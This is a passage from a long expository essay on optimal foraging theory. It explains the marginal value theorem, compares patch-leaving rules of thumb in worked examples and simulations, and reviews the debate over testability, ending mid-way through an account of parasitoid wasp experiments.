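# Foraging rules of thumb: how animals gather resources nearly optimally without planning

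## When to leave a patch, and what counts as a rule of thumb

Optimal foraging theory is a set of mathematical models in behavioural ecology, the branch of biology that studies the benefits and drawbacks of an animal's behaviour. Ecologists have been building these models since the late 1960s. The modeller starts with a choice an animal faces while feeding, such as which prey to attack or how long to search one bush before flying to the next. The modeller then calculates which option would yield the most food for the time spent and compares the answer with what real animals do.

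Many animals come fairly close to that answer. Biologists usually explain this by saying that the animals follow rules of thumb, not that they solve equations. A rule of thumb is a simple procedure that turns one or a few cues into an action without computing the best action. For example, an animal might leave a bush after a minute without finding a berry. Psychologists call much the same thing a heuristic. One of the two decisions that foraging theorists have studied most is when to leave a patch, a place with concentrated food that runs down as the forager feeds. This decision is the easiest place to see how a crude procedure can come close to the calculated best, and what an observer may conclude when it does.

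### The marginal value theorem

Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, breaks models of this kind into a decision, a currency and a set of constraints. The decision is whatever the animal controls, here how long it stays in each patch, though the word doesn't imply deliberation. The currency is the quantity the modeller assumes the animal maximises. In the basic patch model this is the intake rate, which is food gained divided by all time spent, including travel, averaged over many patches.

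The constraints are the facts the animal cannot change. It cannot look for a new patch while it feeds in the old one. It goes without food during the travel time between leaving one patch and reaching the next. The total food it has gathered in a patch, plotted against time since arrival, forms a gain curve that starts at zero, climbs, and flattens as the food runs out.

Suppose all patches are identical. Write g(t) for the food gathered in a stay of t seconds and T for the travel time. Each round of travelling and feeding takes t + T seconds, so the intake rate is

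R(t) = g(t) / (t + T).

At the best stay a small change in t makes no difference to R, so its derivative is zero. That gives g′(t) × (t + T) = g(t), or

g′(t) = g(t) / (t + T).

A forager does best if it leaves a patch when the current yield, the food that one more second there would bring, has fallen to the habitat's average yield per second. That average covers the whole round, including travel between patches. Eric Charnov published this result in 1976 as the marginal value theorem.

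*A random walk on Area Restricted Search* (2020) uses a graph to show the best time to leave a patch. Travel time lies to the left of the gain curve, and a straight line runs from the start of travel to the point where it just touches the curve. The slope of the line is the highest intake rate available, and the point of contact marks the best stay. A longer journey moves the start further left, which makes the line flatter and the point of contact later, so longer travel should mean longer stays. If patches differ in quality, the forager should leave each one when its current yield drops to the same level, which means staying longer in the rich ones.

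The theorem gives a condition that the best length of stay satisfies. Stephens warns that this does not mean the animal measures its current yield and compares it with an average, a point readers often miss. A forager could satisfy the condition by timing its stay.

### A worked example

A forager that searches at random finds food in proportion to what is left, so its yield falls exponentially, as Davidson and El Hady (2018), in *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process*, show. Take a patch that holds 100 units of food, from which the forager gathers at a rate of one tenth of the remainder per second. After t seconds it has

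g(t) = 100(1 − e^(−0.1t)).

Putting this into the theorem and writing x for 0.1t gives

e^x = 1 + x + 0.1T.

With a travel time of 10 seconds, the solution is x ≈ 1.146, a stay of about 11.5 seconds. The forager gathers about 68 units and leaves 32 behind, an amount biologists call the giving-up density. Its intake rate over the full 21.5 seconds, including travel, is 3.18 units per second, which equals the rate the patch is yielding when the forager leaves.

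The table gives the results of other stays, for this habitat and for one where travel takes 40 seconds.

| Stay (seconds) | Intake rate, 10 s travel | Share of best | Intake rate, 40 s travel | Share of best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2.62 | 83% | 0.87 | 61% |
| 8 | 3.06 | 96% | 1.15 | 80% |
| 11.5 | 3.18 | 100% | 1.33 | 92% |
| 15 | 3.11 | 98% | 1.41 | 98% |
| 16 | 3.07 | 97% | 1.43 | 99% |
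| 19.4 | 2.91 | 92% | 1.44 | 100% |
| 25 | 2.62 | 83% | 1.41 | 98% |

With short travel, a forager can leave after either 8 or 16 seconds and still collect more than 96 percent of the maximum. Any smooth curve is level at its peak, so the loss grows roughly with the square of the error, and here a 2-second error reduces the intake by about 1 percent. Leaving late also reduces intake less than leaving early by the same amount, which matters when interpreting reports of overstaying, where animals remain longer than the theorem's optimum.

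A forager that ignores travel time also does well. If the journey lengthens from 10 to 40 seconds, the best stay rises to about 19.4 seconds, but an animal that keeps leaving after 11.5 seconds still gets 92 percent of the new maximum. One that always left after 15 seconds would get 98 percent of the maximum in each habitat.

Davidson and El Hady found something similar in simulations where the forager's decision to leave was noisy. Small amounts of noise made stays more variable but left average intake near the optimum, although larger amounts reduced intake.

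The flatness depends on food running down gradually, and an imprecise rule can lose much more where it doesn't. If a patch yields 10 units per second for 10 seconds and then nothing, again with 10 seconds of travel, the forager should leave the moment the food stops. Leaving 2 seconds early lowers its overall intake rate by 11 percent, and leaving 2 seconds late lowers it by 9 percent. These losses are roughly ten times those from the same error on the smooth curve.

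High intake is weak evidence that a forager has a good decision procedure, because on a gain curve like the first one, stays of very different lengths yield nearly the same intake. The lengths of the stays are better evidence, though they still leave much about the procedure uncertain.

### Fixed rules, learned values and plans

Three foragers could all leave the smooth patches after 11.5 seconds and have quite different things going on inside them.

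One animal follows a fixed rule and leaves each patch after 11.5 seconds. Natural selection set this internal timer because ancestors with other settings ate less, and nothing the animal experiences changes it.

Another animal uses a learned value. It keeps a running average of its rate of food intake, including travel time, and leaves when the patch yields less than that. This is a form of model-free learning, which means learning from reward which actions work well, without learning to predict how the environment responds. The animal has learned how much food a second of foraging usually brings, but it doesn't predict what the patch would yield if it stayed.

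The remaining forager is a planner, an agent that represents the likely results of different actions and chooses by comparing them. It has some representation of the gain curve and of the distance to the next patch, and it compares staying for 8, 12 and 16 seconds. If it built that representation from experience, it used model-based learning, learning to predict how the environment responds and using the predictions to choose or train actions.

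The timer and the running average both count as rules of thumb, since an animal using either one doesn't compute the best action. The two rules differ in where their settings come from.

Each forager must get its setting from somewhere, and the theorem doesn't specify where. Eliassen (2009) asks how a forager could know the average intake rate of its habitat, or even its own current rate, when it finds food by chance. One answer is that it could learn the average. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005), in *Simple heuristics and rules of thumb*, point to a simple procedure for doing this while foraging efficiently, published by John McNamara and Alasdair Houston in 1985. Pierce and Ollason (1987), in *Eight Reasons Why Optimal Foraging Theory Is a Complete Waste of Time*, cite the same work against the theory, because such a learner would need infinite time to reach the exact optimum. This matters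 little when the optimum is flat, since an animal that stays 2 seconds away from it loses about 1 percent of its food.

If all three foragers leave at 11.5 seconds, an observer cannot tell which one they are watching from the match with the optimum. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer distinguish a policy, meaning how behaviour depends on circumstances, from the mechanism that generates it, and many mechanisms can generate the same policy.

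In Davidson and El Hady's model, an internal quantity changes during the stay, and the animal leaves when that quantity reaches a threshold. Depending on the model's settings, each find of food pushes the quantity either away from the threshold, which prolongs the stay, or towards it, which shortens the stay. These opposite rules both produce exactly the departure time of the marginal value theorem when food arrives in a steady stream, the decision is free of noise and the forager knows the habitat average. As the decision gets noisier, average intake falls further under the rule by which finding food shortens the stay, and with a great deal of noise a forager using that rule also stays too long on average. The rules also perform differently when the forager is uncertain about what a patch holds, and which one then yields more food depends on how food varies between patches.

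To tell these rules apart, the observer has to change the habitat. Suppose the 10-second habitat contains an occasional poor patch with 50 units instead of 100. An animal with the timer still leaves at 11.5 seconds. An animal that leaves after eating 68 units, which until now meant staying as long as the timer, keeps waiting because the patch holds only 50. The animal with the running average leaves after about 4.5 seconds, when the yield has dropped to 3.18 units per second, and so does a planner that can tell the patch is poor.

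An experimenter can separate those last two by lengthening the journey to 40 seconds and letting the forager see that the next patch is far away. The planner can stay 19.4 seconds the first time. The learner needs several long journeys before its average drops and its stays lengthen, and the animal with the timer never adjusts. Researchers can also fit rival rules to the length of every stay and see which predicts best, as *Foraging animals use dynamic Bayesian updating to model meta-uncertainty in environment representations* did for mice.

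The standard patch problem is also a poor test of planning. *Control over patch encounters changes foraging behavior* points out that when a forager meets patches at a fixed rate whatever it does, the average reward rate is all it needs to know about the future to decide when to leave. When it leaves affects how much food it gets, but not what kinds of patches it finds afterwards. Looking ahead becomes useful when a choice now changes the options available later. A forager can therefore behave optimally in the standard problem by keeping a running estimate of its average reward rate, and its success doesn't show how it would perform in a setting that requires looking ahead.

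### A rule is good only relative to an environment

Hutchinson and Gigerenzer argue that asking which simple rules are good is an incomplete question, because how well a heuristic works compared with others depends on the environment and the criterion used to judge it.

Their best illustration from biology is the ant *Leptothorax albipennis*, which nests in narrow cracks in rock and has to judge whether a cavity is large enough. The cavities are irregular, so measuring length and width would not help much. Instead, a scouting ant explores the cavity for a fixed period on a winding path that covers the floor fairly evenly, laying a scent trail that it can recognise as its own. It then leaves, returns, and explores the floor again on a different path. It judges the cavity's size by how often it crosses its old trail, because the trail is denser on a smaller floor and the ant crosses it more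 often. In theory, halving the area should double the rate of crossings. Researchers who tested the ants found that the rate rose by a factor of 1.96.

The ant can judge a cavity's size accurately without doing geometry because three conditions hold. The first visit lasts a fixed time, so the trail is about the same length in every cavity. The path is irregular enough to cover the floor, and the scent is the ant's own. If any of these conditions failed, the same rule would give a wrong estimate. For example, an ant that laid twice the usual length of trail on its first visit would cross it twice as often on its second, and would judge the cavity to be half its real size.

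In laboratory "self-control" experiments, an animal chooses between a small reward soon and a larger one later. Animals tend to take the small one even when waiting would bring them more food over the session, which has troubled biologists. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer report a suggestion by David Stephens and Dack Anderson (2001) that the animals may be following a rule of maximising short-term gain, which works well when the same rewards appear as a choice between staying in a patch and leaving it. In that choice, the option with the better short-term rate is also better in the long run. Animals encounter patches in the wild, whereas the experimental apparatus is new to them.

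This neat explanation warrants slight suspicion, because someone who notices that a rule works badly in one environment can usually think of another in which it would work well. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer call a rule "ecologically rational" if it performs well in a given environment. They distinguish this from the claim that the rule is an adaptation, meaning that natural selection shaped it for that environment, which requires further evidence.

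### Can a model of the best behaviour fail?

That worry is much older than their paper. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) accused evolutionary biologists of habitually explaining traits in a way that no evidence could refute. They argued that when one story about why a trait is useful fails, biologists replace it with another of the same type and never ask whether the trait might have arisen for a different kind of reason.

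One of Gould and Lewontin's examples concerns bluebirds. David Barash mounted a stuffed male near two nests on three occasions and found that the resident males' aggression towards the model and towards their own mates declined after the eggs were laid. He concluded that males guard against being cuckolded while it can still happen. Gould and Lewontin noted that he had not tested the simpler explanation that the males had learned to recognise the dummy. Other researchers repeated the experiment with a related species and found no such guarding. They suggested that replacement mates might be scarce in that species, making possessiveness too risky for males, and counted both results as consistent with evolutionary theory.

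Pierce and Ollason objected to foraging theory on the grounds that an investigator can always find, after the fact, some function for which the observed behaviour is optimal. Their example is Richard Cowie's 1977 experiment on great tits, in which the birds stayed longer in each patch than Cowie had predicted. Cowie then included the difference between the energy used in travelling and in searching, which he had earlier treated as negligible. The revised prediction fitted, but he had not measured the energy used in either activity. Pierce and Ollason compare such changes to the epicycles that astronomers added to circular orbits around the earth, which gave accurate predictions from a wrong model.

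The worked example shows that if the extra energy used in travelling is left as a free parameter, some value of it will make almost any overstaying optimal. Energy used at the same rate in the patch and on the journey drops out of the calculation, but extra use during travel lengthens the best stay. If the birds stay 14 seconds where the theorem prescribes 11.5, assuming that travelling uses 1.6 units per second more than searching makes 14 seconds exactly optimal. If they stay 18 seconds, the required difference is 3.7 units per second.

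But a physiologist can measure the energy used in flight, and a measured value of 0.5 would refute the excuse. Pierce and Ollason themselves say that Cowie should have measured it. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer accept repeated revision of a model provided each added assumption then passes a further, independent test. Pierce and Ollason's complaint about how Cowie finished his analysis is fair, but it does not establish that the models are untestable.

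In their published reply, *Evolutionary Insights Should Not Be Wasted*, Stearns and Schmid-Hempel (1987) concede some of the practical problems with analysing foraging behaviour but reject the rest of the criticism as a misreading of what optimality modellers claim. Most modellers assume that an animal maximises a stated currency under stated constraints, then test a prediction derived from those assumptions. They are testing the assumptions together, not setting out to test whether animals are optimal, so a failed prediction means that at least one assumption is wrong.

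Some of the theory's predictions have failed. Stephens, who was sympathetic to the theory, reported that he and John Krebs had reviewed 125 studies and found only 11 unambiguous quantitative fits, even when they took the original interpretations at face value. About 64 percent of the studies were not designed to test quantitative predictions. The companion model of diet choice implies that a forager should either always take a given type of prey or never take it, but experiments have consistently rejected this. Models that maximise average intake also imply that a forager should not care whether its food supply is steady or erratic if the average is the same, but animals do care. Stephens gave up strict rate maximising for the milder view that foragers prefer more food in less time.

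In almost every case studied, animals stayed longer in a patch when the travel time between patches was longer, as predicted. Stephens knew of two exceptions, and thought this might be the most general empirical trend to come out of this style of modelling. But he also reports McNamara's argument that any rate-maximising model would predict the same trend, whatever the details of the leaving rule. The best-supported prediction is therefore of little use for telling one rule from another.

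The objection has much less force when the models are used as a yardstick for comparing rules. We can calculate that a forager leaving at 8 seconds collects 96 percent of the maximum, and this holds whether or not selection ever favoured a high intake rate. We can therefore compare rules without explaining how they arose. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer recommend the models for this purpose among others, but they caution that the optimum applies to the modeller's simplified environment, and the best behaviour there may not be good in a real wood where hawks hunt.

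## An idealised forager: which simple rule comes closest to the optimum

The forager in most mathematical models has no predators or competitors and only has to decide when to move on. In the worked example, food arrived in a smooth stream, so the forager could tell exactly what the patch was yielding. But model foragers often find prey one at a time and by chance, as real ones usually do. A forager that has found nothing for six seconds can't be sure whether the patch is nearly empty or its luck is bad. It has three cues: how many items it has found, how long ago it arrived, and how long ago it made its last find. The classical leaving rules differ in which of these cues they use, and how.

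### Five rules in two patches

Suppose a forager that kept searching one patch would find items 2, 4, 7, 15 and 24 seconds after arriving. In a poorer patch, it would find them after 4, 18, 30 and 45 seconds. The table shows the five rules applied to both patches, with settings chosen only for illustration.

| Rule | Procedure | Richer patch | Poorer patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed number | Leave after 4 finds | Leaves at 15 s, 4 finds | Leaves at 45 s, 4 finds |
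| Fixed time | Leave 12 s after arriving | Leaves at 12 s, 3 finds | Leaves at 12 s, 1 find |
| Fixed giving-up time | Leave after 6 s without a find | Leaves at 13 s, 3 finds | Leaves at 10 s, 1 find |
| Incremental | Allow 5 s, and add 4 s for each find | Leaves at 21 s, 4 finds | Leaves at 9 s, 1 find |
| Decremental | Allow 20 s, and take off 3 s for each find | Leaves at 11 s, 3 finds | Leaves at 17 s, 1 find |

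The fixed-number forager spends 45 seconds in the poorer patch because it stays until it has found its four items. *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils* points out that this makes counting a bad rule where patches vary greatly in quality, and that staying for a fixed time also wastes effort in patches that yield little or nothing.

A giving-up time is a mild form of incremental rule, since each find restarts the clock. Under the full incremental rule, the extra time from successive finds also adds up. After three quick finds in the richer patch, the forager keeps searching through an eight-second gap and collects a fourth item that it would miss under the giving-up rule. The decremental rule has the opposite effect and keeps the forager longer in the poorer patch. That seems a poor strategy here, though in some habitats a find is a good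 reason to leave sooner.

### What a find reveals about the rest of the patch

Each item a forager finds leaves one fewer in the patch, but it is also evidence that the patch started out rich, because quick finds are more likely where there is more to find. The best rule for when to leave therefore depends on how prey are spread among patches, as Yoh Iwasa, Masahiko Higashi and Norio Yamamura showed in *Prey distribution as a factor determining the choice of optimal foraging strategy* (1981).

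A short calculation gives the reason. Suppose patches hold m items on average, with variance V (the average squared difference from m), and a forager makes a find at the very moment it arrives. The chance of such a find is proportional to the number of items present, so the patches where it happens are richer than average. They held m + V/m items on average before the find. One item has now gone, which leaves an expected

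m + V/m − 1.

Before the find the forager expected m, so the find has changed its expectation by V/m − 1.

If all patches hold the same number of items, V is zero. The forager learns nothing from a find, and there is one item fewer, so it should leave sooner. If prey settle at random across the habitat, the number per patch follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. What the forager learns from a find then exactly offsets the loss of the item, and the find should make no difference to the length of the stay. If prey are clumped, so that many patches hold little and a few hold a lot, V is larger than m. A find then raises the expected number of items left, so the forager should stay longer.

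The same pattern holds later in the visit. The next table shows how many items a forager should expect to be left in a patch after five seconds. Patches hold 10 items on average, and the forager searches at random, finding an average of a tenth of the remaining items per second. The number of clumped prey per patch follows a negative binomial distribution, a standard description of clumping in ecology, with a variance of 110.

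| Finds in the first 5 s | Identical patches | Randomly scattered prey | Clumped prey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8 | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 6 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 4 | 6.1 | 8.6 |

Suppose the forager should leave once it expects fewer than five items to remain. After six finds it should leave if patches are identical and stay if prey are clumped. After two finds it should do the reverse. With randomly scattered prey it can ignore its finds and leave after 6.9 seconds. Counting suits identical patches, a fixed time suits random scatter, and an incremental rule suits clumps. In an intermediate habitat, where each patch has 20 hiding places that are each equally likely to be full or empty, an immediate find lowers the expected remainder by half an item, so a gentler decremental rule suits it.

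Iwasa and colleagues suggested that a forager might do best to leave when its estimate of the current yield falls to a critical level. Green (2004), in *A simpler, more general method of finding the optimal foraging strategy*, notes that this is right for some habitats and wrong for others, and that later researchers repeated the mistake. John McNamara had explained in 1982 that a forager in a patch of unknown quality gains information as well as prey. In the clumped habitat above, an immediate find doubles the expected contents from 10 items to 20. Early in a visit, a forager can therefore do better by continuing to search a patch that seems poor, in case it turns out to be rich. Later there is less left to learn, so the forager should require a higher estimated yield to stay.

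This makes the optimum complicated, but a simple rule can come very close to it. Green (1990), in *Can Optimal Foraging Stabilize a Predator-Prey System?*, calculated the best rule for clumped prey when the forager searches each patch systematically from end to end. Green worked backwards from the end of the visit, checking for each combination of time spent and prey found whether continuing could still beat the habitat's average rate. In one habitat, patches held five prey on average, about 30 percent of patches were empty, and travel took a tenth as long as a complete search.

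The leaving times of the best rule lay almost on a straight line, so Green tried a forager that follows a simple time limit. On arriving in a patch, it allows itself 7.5 percent of the time a complete search takes. It adds another 13 percent for each find and leaves when the time runs out. Its intake was less than 0.05 percent below the best possible, while a forager that searched every patch to the end would collect only 56 percent of the maximum. Jeffrey Waage had proposed this kind of timing mechanism for a parasitic wasp in 1979.

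The toy also performs well when its settings don't suit the habitat. When prey are half as dense, its best settings are 11.7 percent on arrival and 26.8 percent per find. If the toy uses the best settings for one habitat in the other, it still collects about 90 percent of the maximum.

In the 2004 paper, Green applied the same kind of calculation to an experiment that Steven Lima had run with downy woodpeckers. The birds searched artificial trees with 24 holes each. Sixty percent of the trees were empty, and the rest had bits of sunflower seed in exactly 12 holes. A bird that left a tree if the first three holes were empty, and otherwise searched the whole tree, would collect almost 98 percent of the maximum. The real birds gave up after varying numbers of empty holes and still collected more than 94 percent.

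Under the exact optimum for these trees, a bird should also leave if it finds seeds too quickly. If it finds nine in the first ten holes, for example, only three are left in the other fourteen. An early find is a reason to stay because it proves that the tree isn't empty. By the ninth, the bird has nothing more to learn about the tree, and each find only reduces the number of seeds left. Neither a purely incremental nor a purely decremental rule can capture both effects.

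### One running total

The model of Davidson and El Hady, in which an internal quantity triggers departure at a threshold, covers both incremental and decremental rules. That quantity is a running total x, which starts at zero on arrival and changes according to

change in x per second = drift − food intake + noise.

The drift is a constant push on the total, whether or not the forager finds anything. With a positive drift and a positive threshold, time moves the total towards departure and food moves it back, which is an incremental rule. With zero drift and a negative threshold, only food moves the total, so the forager is counting. A pure counter can get stuck in a poor patch, so Davidson and El Hady added a version called robust counting. Its drift is slightly negative, so both time and food move the total towards the negative threshold.

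These settings fit the patch from the worked example, which holds 100 units and yields 10 per second at first. A forager with a drift of +10 should have a threshold of about 46, and one with a drift of −2 should have one of about −91. Both then leave after the optimal 11.5 seconds. The next table shows what happens when they meet an occasional poorer or richer patch.

| Patch holds | Best stay | Incremental (drift +10) | Robust counting (drift −2) |
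| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 units | 4.5 s | 7.2 s | 23 s |
| 100 units | 11.5 s | 11.5 s | 11.5 s |
| 150 units | 15.5 s | 16.9 s | 7.2 s |

The incremental forager overstays a little in both unusual patches but adjusts in the right direction, while the robust counter adjusts in the wrong one. Davidson and El Hady found the same in simulations where initial food density varied between patches with a standard deviation of 30 percent of the mean. The incremental rule came close to the best intake, while robust counting lost food by staying too long in poor patches.

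The ranking reversed when the patches were identical and food came in large pieces. Foragers using robust counting then gathered more than those using the incremental rule. They even exceeded the marginal value theorem's supposed maximum, because the theorem assumes that food flows continuously. When food comes in pieces, the yield drops only when the forager removes one, so the best time to leave is right after a find. A forager that counts tends to leave then, whereas one using an incremental rule leaves during a wait.

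A forager with one drift and one threshold also cannot adjust its stays optimally to differences in both patch density and patch size. Davidson and El Hady derived the best drift for each, and the two values conflict. The best drift for size also puts the threshold at zero, where the total starts, so a little noise can trigger a departure at the wrong time.

### Every rule that uses only the count and the gap

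Comparing a few named rules leaves open whether some other rule would do better. Kilpatrick and El Hady (2026), in *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging*, addressed this by considering every rule that uses only the number of finds so far and the time since the last one. Any such rule can be written as a function g(k), which is how long the forager will wait after its kth find before leaving. For a fixed giving-up time, g is the same for every k. For a fixed count of four, g is very large up to the third find and zero at the fourth. g rises with k for incremental rules and falls for decremental ones.

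They could calculate the intake of any such rule exactly. In their model a patch starts with a yield of λ items per unit of time, and each find lowers the yield by a fixed amount ρ, so after k finds it is λ − kρ. If the forager waits up to g(k) for the next item, the chance that one arrives in time is

p = 1 − e^(−(λ − kρ)g(k)),

and the average time spent waiting is p divided by the yield. Multiplying these chances gives the probability of reaching each find. Adding up the finds and the waits gives the average harvest and the average stay, and from those the intake rate. Kilpatrick and El Hady could then adjust g(k) one value at a time until nothing improved it further.

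They compared every forager with an all-knowing one, which sees on arrival what type of patch it is in and follows the marginal value theorem. Travel always took 5 units of time. In the uniform habitat, each patch held 10 items and at first yielded 2.5 per unit of time. The best g(k) was in effect a rule to leave after a fixed number of finds, and it reached 99.9 percent of the all-knowing forager's intake. With these numbers, the best count is eight, because after seven finds the patch still yields 0.75 items per unit of time, just above the habitat's average of 0.747, and after eight it yields only 0.5. Seeing the type of patch is no advantage when there is only one type, so the all-knowing forager also leaves after eight finds.

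The other habitat mixed rich patches of 16 items with poor ones of 4. Here the best g(k) reached 95.3 percent. Tolerance for gaps was short and nearly constant for the first few finds, then jumped roughly tenfold at the fifth. A poor patch holds only four items, so after a fifth find the patch must be rich and a long gap is only bad luck.

The short tolerance before the jump filters out most poor patches. If the forager waits at most half a unit of time for its first item, it will find one in 86 percent of rich patches but only 39 percent of poor ones. The forager has no concept of patch types, but the difference between them is built into the shape of its rule.

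An earlier paper, *Uncertainty drives deviations in normative foraging decision strategies* (Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady, 2021), helps to explain this shape. It models a forager that constantly updates the probability that its patch is rich. If every patch is the same, the best such forager only needs to count its finds. If some patches are empty and the rest hold many items, it should wait a set time for the first find and, if one comes, count from there. The paper also shows that uncertainty makes even an ideal forager stay longer in poor patches and leave rich ones earlier than the marginal value theorem prescribes, so a good rule should produce some overstaying.

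Kilpatrick and El Hady also compared the best fixed count with the best fixed giving-up time as patches became less alike. They kept the average initial yield at 2.5 while raising one patch type's yield and lowering the other's by equal amounts. Over the range they tested, intake under the fixed count fell from 99.9 percent of the all-knowing forager's to 27 percent, while intake under the fixed giving-up time stayed near 89 percent. The two rules did equally well when the patch types lay 24.1 percent above and below the average. They therefore predict that a find should shorten the rest of the stay in uniform habitats and lengthen it once richness varies by more than about a quarter.

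The direction of that prediction agrees with Iwasa and colleagues, but the figure of a quarter probably holds only for habitats like the simulated one. If half the patches are rich and patches average 10 items, the formula V/m − 1 implies that an immediate find raises the expected number of items left once the types differ from the average by more than about 32 percent. With an average of 100 items, the threshold is 10 percent. The 24 percent mark is instead the point at which one particular rule starts to gather more than another, and it comes from one set of yields and travel times.

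### A good rule can be hard to find

So far, each forager has started with the best values for its rule, but something has to set those values. Eliassen distinguishes uncertainty about the patch from uncertainty about the habitat as a whole, and notes that most studies have treated only one at a time. Kilpatrick and El Hady's simulations include foragers that face both.

One of these was a model-free learner with a list of possible giving-up times. It kept a running score for each, based on the intake from patches where it had used that time. It usually chose the best-scoring time but occasionally tried another at random, less often as it gained experience. The other forager used probabilities, updated with every find and every moment without one, to estimate the initial yields of the two patch types and which type it was currently in. It left when the patch's expected yield fell below its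 running estimate of the habitat's average intake.

In the habitat with two patch types, the learner settled at 74 to 80 percent of the all-knowing forager's intake, and the belief-based forager at 95 to 96 percent. Errors in their starting estimates made little difference. The best possible g(k), which uses no beliefs about patches, reaches 95.3 percent. A simple rule with ideal settings therefore does as well as updating beliefs, and the gap of about twenty points appears only when the forager has to find those settings itself.

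About six points of this gap come from the limited choice of rules, because the learner could choose only among fixed giving-up times, and the best of those reaches 89.3 percent. The remaining nine to fifteen points come from the learner's failure to settle on the best time available. Settling on it is hard because a good giving-up time can, by chance, score badly after a few poor patches. The learner gets only one score per visit, whereas the belief-based forager learns from each find and each gap between finds.

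Both figures depend on how Kilpatrick and El Hady built the two foragers. They gave the belief-based one the number of patch types, which was two, and the fixed amount by which each find lowers the yield. The learner started without this information, and it estimated its intake rate crudely, by averaging the rates of separate visits. A short visit therefore counted as much as a long one, although the lifetime intake rate is total food divided by total time. A learner that kept running totals of food and time might do better. This learner fell well short of the best rule of its kind, but the result does not show that every model-free learner must.

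An animal that inherits a rule with good settings doesn't have to search for them, but the settings can become outdated. Kilpatrick and El Hady fixed the count and the giving-up time at their best values and then changed the cost of travel. With either rule, the forager lost more than a tenth of the attainable intake in both habitats, whether the cost rose or fell. Green's wind-up toy lost about the same when it moved to a habitat with a different density of prey. The belief-based forager only had to update its estimate of the average intake, since its beliefs about the patches were still correct.

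### When the beliefs are wrong

The forager's beliefs help only if they are roughly right. Kilpatrick and El Hady tested how accurate they need to be by giving the forager a false estimate of how much each find depletes a patch. It could adjust this estimate by up to 15 percent in either direction, so experience could not correct a larger error. The forager kept its advantage as long as its assumed depletion rate was between 22 percent too low and 47 percent too high.

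Kilpatrick and El Hady describe this as the range in which a belief-based forager does better than any rule that uses only gaps, but they compare it with the best fixed giving-up time, at 89.3 percent. The belief-based forager peaked at 96.3 percent in this test. Its advantage over the best g(k), at 95.3 percent, would be at most one point, and a small error would remove it.

A forager that overestimates depletion leaves too early, and its intake falls gradually as the error grows, but one that underestimates depletion by enough may never leave. For example, a rich patch starts at 4 items per unit of time and holds 16 items, each of which lowers the yield by 0.25 when eaten. A forager that assumes half the true rate of depletion calculates, after eating all 16, that the patch still yields 2 items per unit of time, well above the habitat's average. It therefore keeps waiting in an empty patch,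 and in the simulations it left only because the length of visits was capped. This sudden collapse in intake depends on patches running completely dry. If the yield dwindled without reaching zero, underestimating depletion would do less harm, though the forager would still do badly if its error were large enough.

In this model, the belief-based forager can ignore its uncertainty about the depletion rate with little loss, but not its uncertainty about the type of patch it is in. When Kilpatrick and El Hady replaced its range of possible depletion rates with the single most likely value, it lost 0.3 percentage points. When they also made it commit to the most likely type for its current patch, it lost another 8.8 and fell below the best fixed giving-up time. The depletion rate is the same everywhere, so evidence about it accumulates from patch to patch. The type changes with every visit, and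 a wrong guess makes the forager stay too long or leave too early.

### From simulated foragers to animals

All of Kilpatrick and El Hady's results come from calculation and simulation, with no data from animals. They show what a given rule would collect in a given habitat, but not whether any animal uses the rule or whether the habitat resembles one where animals live. They also leave out the burden on a brain of keeping a set of probabilities up to date, which could easily outweigh an advantage of half a percentage point.

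Adding other foragers can change which rule is best. Spataro and Bernstein (2007), in *Influence of environmental conditions on patch exploitation strategies of parasitoids*, simulated insects that search patches for other insects to lay their eggs in. They tested many leaving rules and found decremental ones most efficient only where there were many patches and few competitors. One likely reason is that competitors leave patches partly used, so even patches that started out identical come to differ.

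It is hard to tell which rule an animal follows from its intake, and sometimes also from how long it stays in patches. When Davidson and El Hady made their simulated forager value extra food less the more it was already getting, it overstayed under both the incremental rule and robust counting. A better test is to change how much patches vary while keeping their average richness the same, and see whether finding food now delays departure instead of hastening it. Davidson and El Hady cite experiments in which bumblebees adjusted their leaving rule in this way but bluegill sunfish did not.

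## Parasitoid wasps: a tendency to stay that fades with time

In theory, a forager that finds food should stay longer in its patch if food is clumped, and leave sooner if every patch holds about the same amount. Biologists have tested such rules on dozens of species of parasitoid, an insect whose young grow up in or on another insect, the host, and kill it. Most parasitoids are wasps. Wajnberg (2006), in *Time allocation strategies in insect parasitoids*, writes that how parasitoids divide their time between patches of hosts is arguably the most studied problem in behavioural ecology of recent decades.

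Hosts usually live in clusters, such as an aphid colony or a batch of moth eggs. In many species a female lays one egg in each host, which feeds one offspring. The female's intake rate is therefore a rate of reproduction, so the modeller doesn't have to guess at an energy budget, as Cowie had to for his great tits. Wajnberg notes that most parasitoids die before they have laid all their eggs, so a female does best by laying as many as it can per hour.

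Unlike an ordinary predator's prey, a parasitoid's host stays in the patch after the wasp has laid eggs in it, and the wasp may find it again. The patch runs down as fewer of its hosts remain unparasitized.

### Turning back at the edge

In *Behavioural Aspects of Foraging in the Parasitoid Nemeritis canescens (Gran.)*, Waage (1977) worked out how one such wasp, now called *Venturia canescens*, decides to leave, and published the mechanism in 1979. The wasp lays its eggs in caterpillars of the Indian meal moth, which live hidden in grain and meal and leave an oily secretion where they feed.

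The wasp treats an area with this scent as a patch. When it enters one, it slows down and begins to stab the meal with its ovipositor, the tube through which it lays eggs. If it crosses the edge, it turns sharply and goes back in. After a while it stops turning back and walks away.

To study the turn, Waage put wasps in a chamber with a net floor and held a scented screen about a millimetre below it. Lowering the screen 12 centimetres removed most of the scent at once, as if the wasp had crossed an edge. In 40 trials with ten wasps, average walking speed rose from 0.19 to 0.64 centimetres per second. Over the first centimetre, the wasps turned an average of 157 degrees, mostly back the way they had come.

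The next experiment tested the effect of scent without hosts. Waage kept one, five or ten caterpillars on a patch of meal for 15 hours, then removed them and let in a wasp. With twelve wasps per treatment, the first visit lasted an average of 7.9 minutes on patches that had held one caterpillar, 12.8 minutes on those that had held five and 32.1 minutes on those that had held ten.

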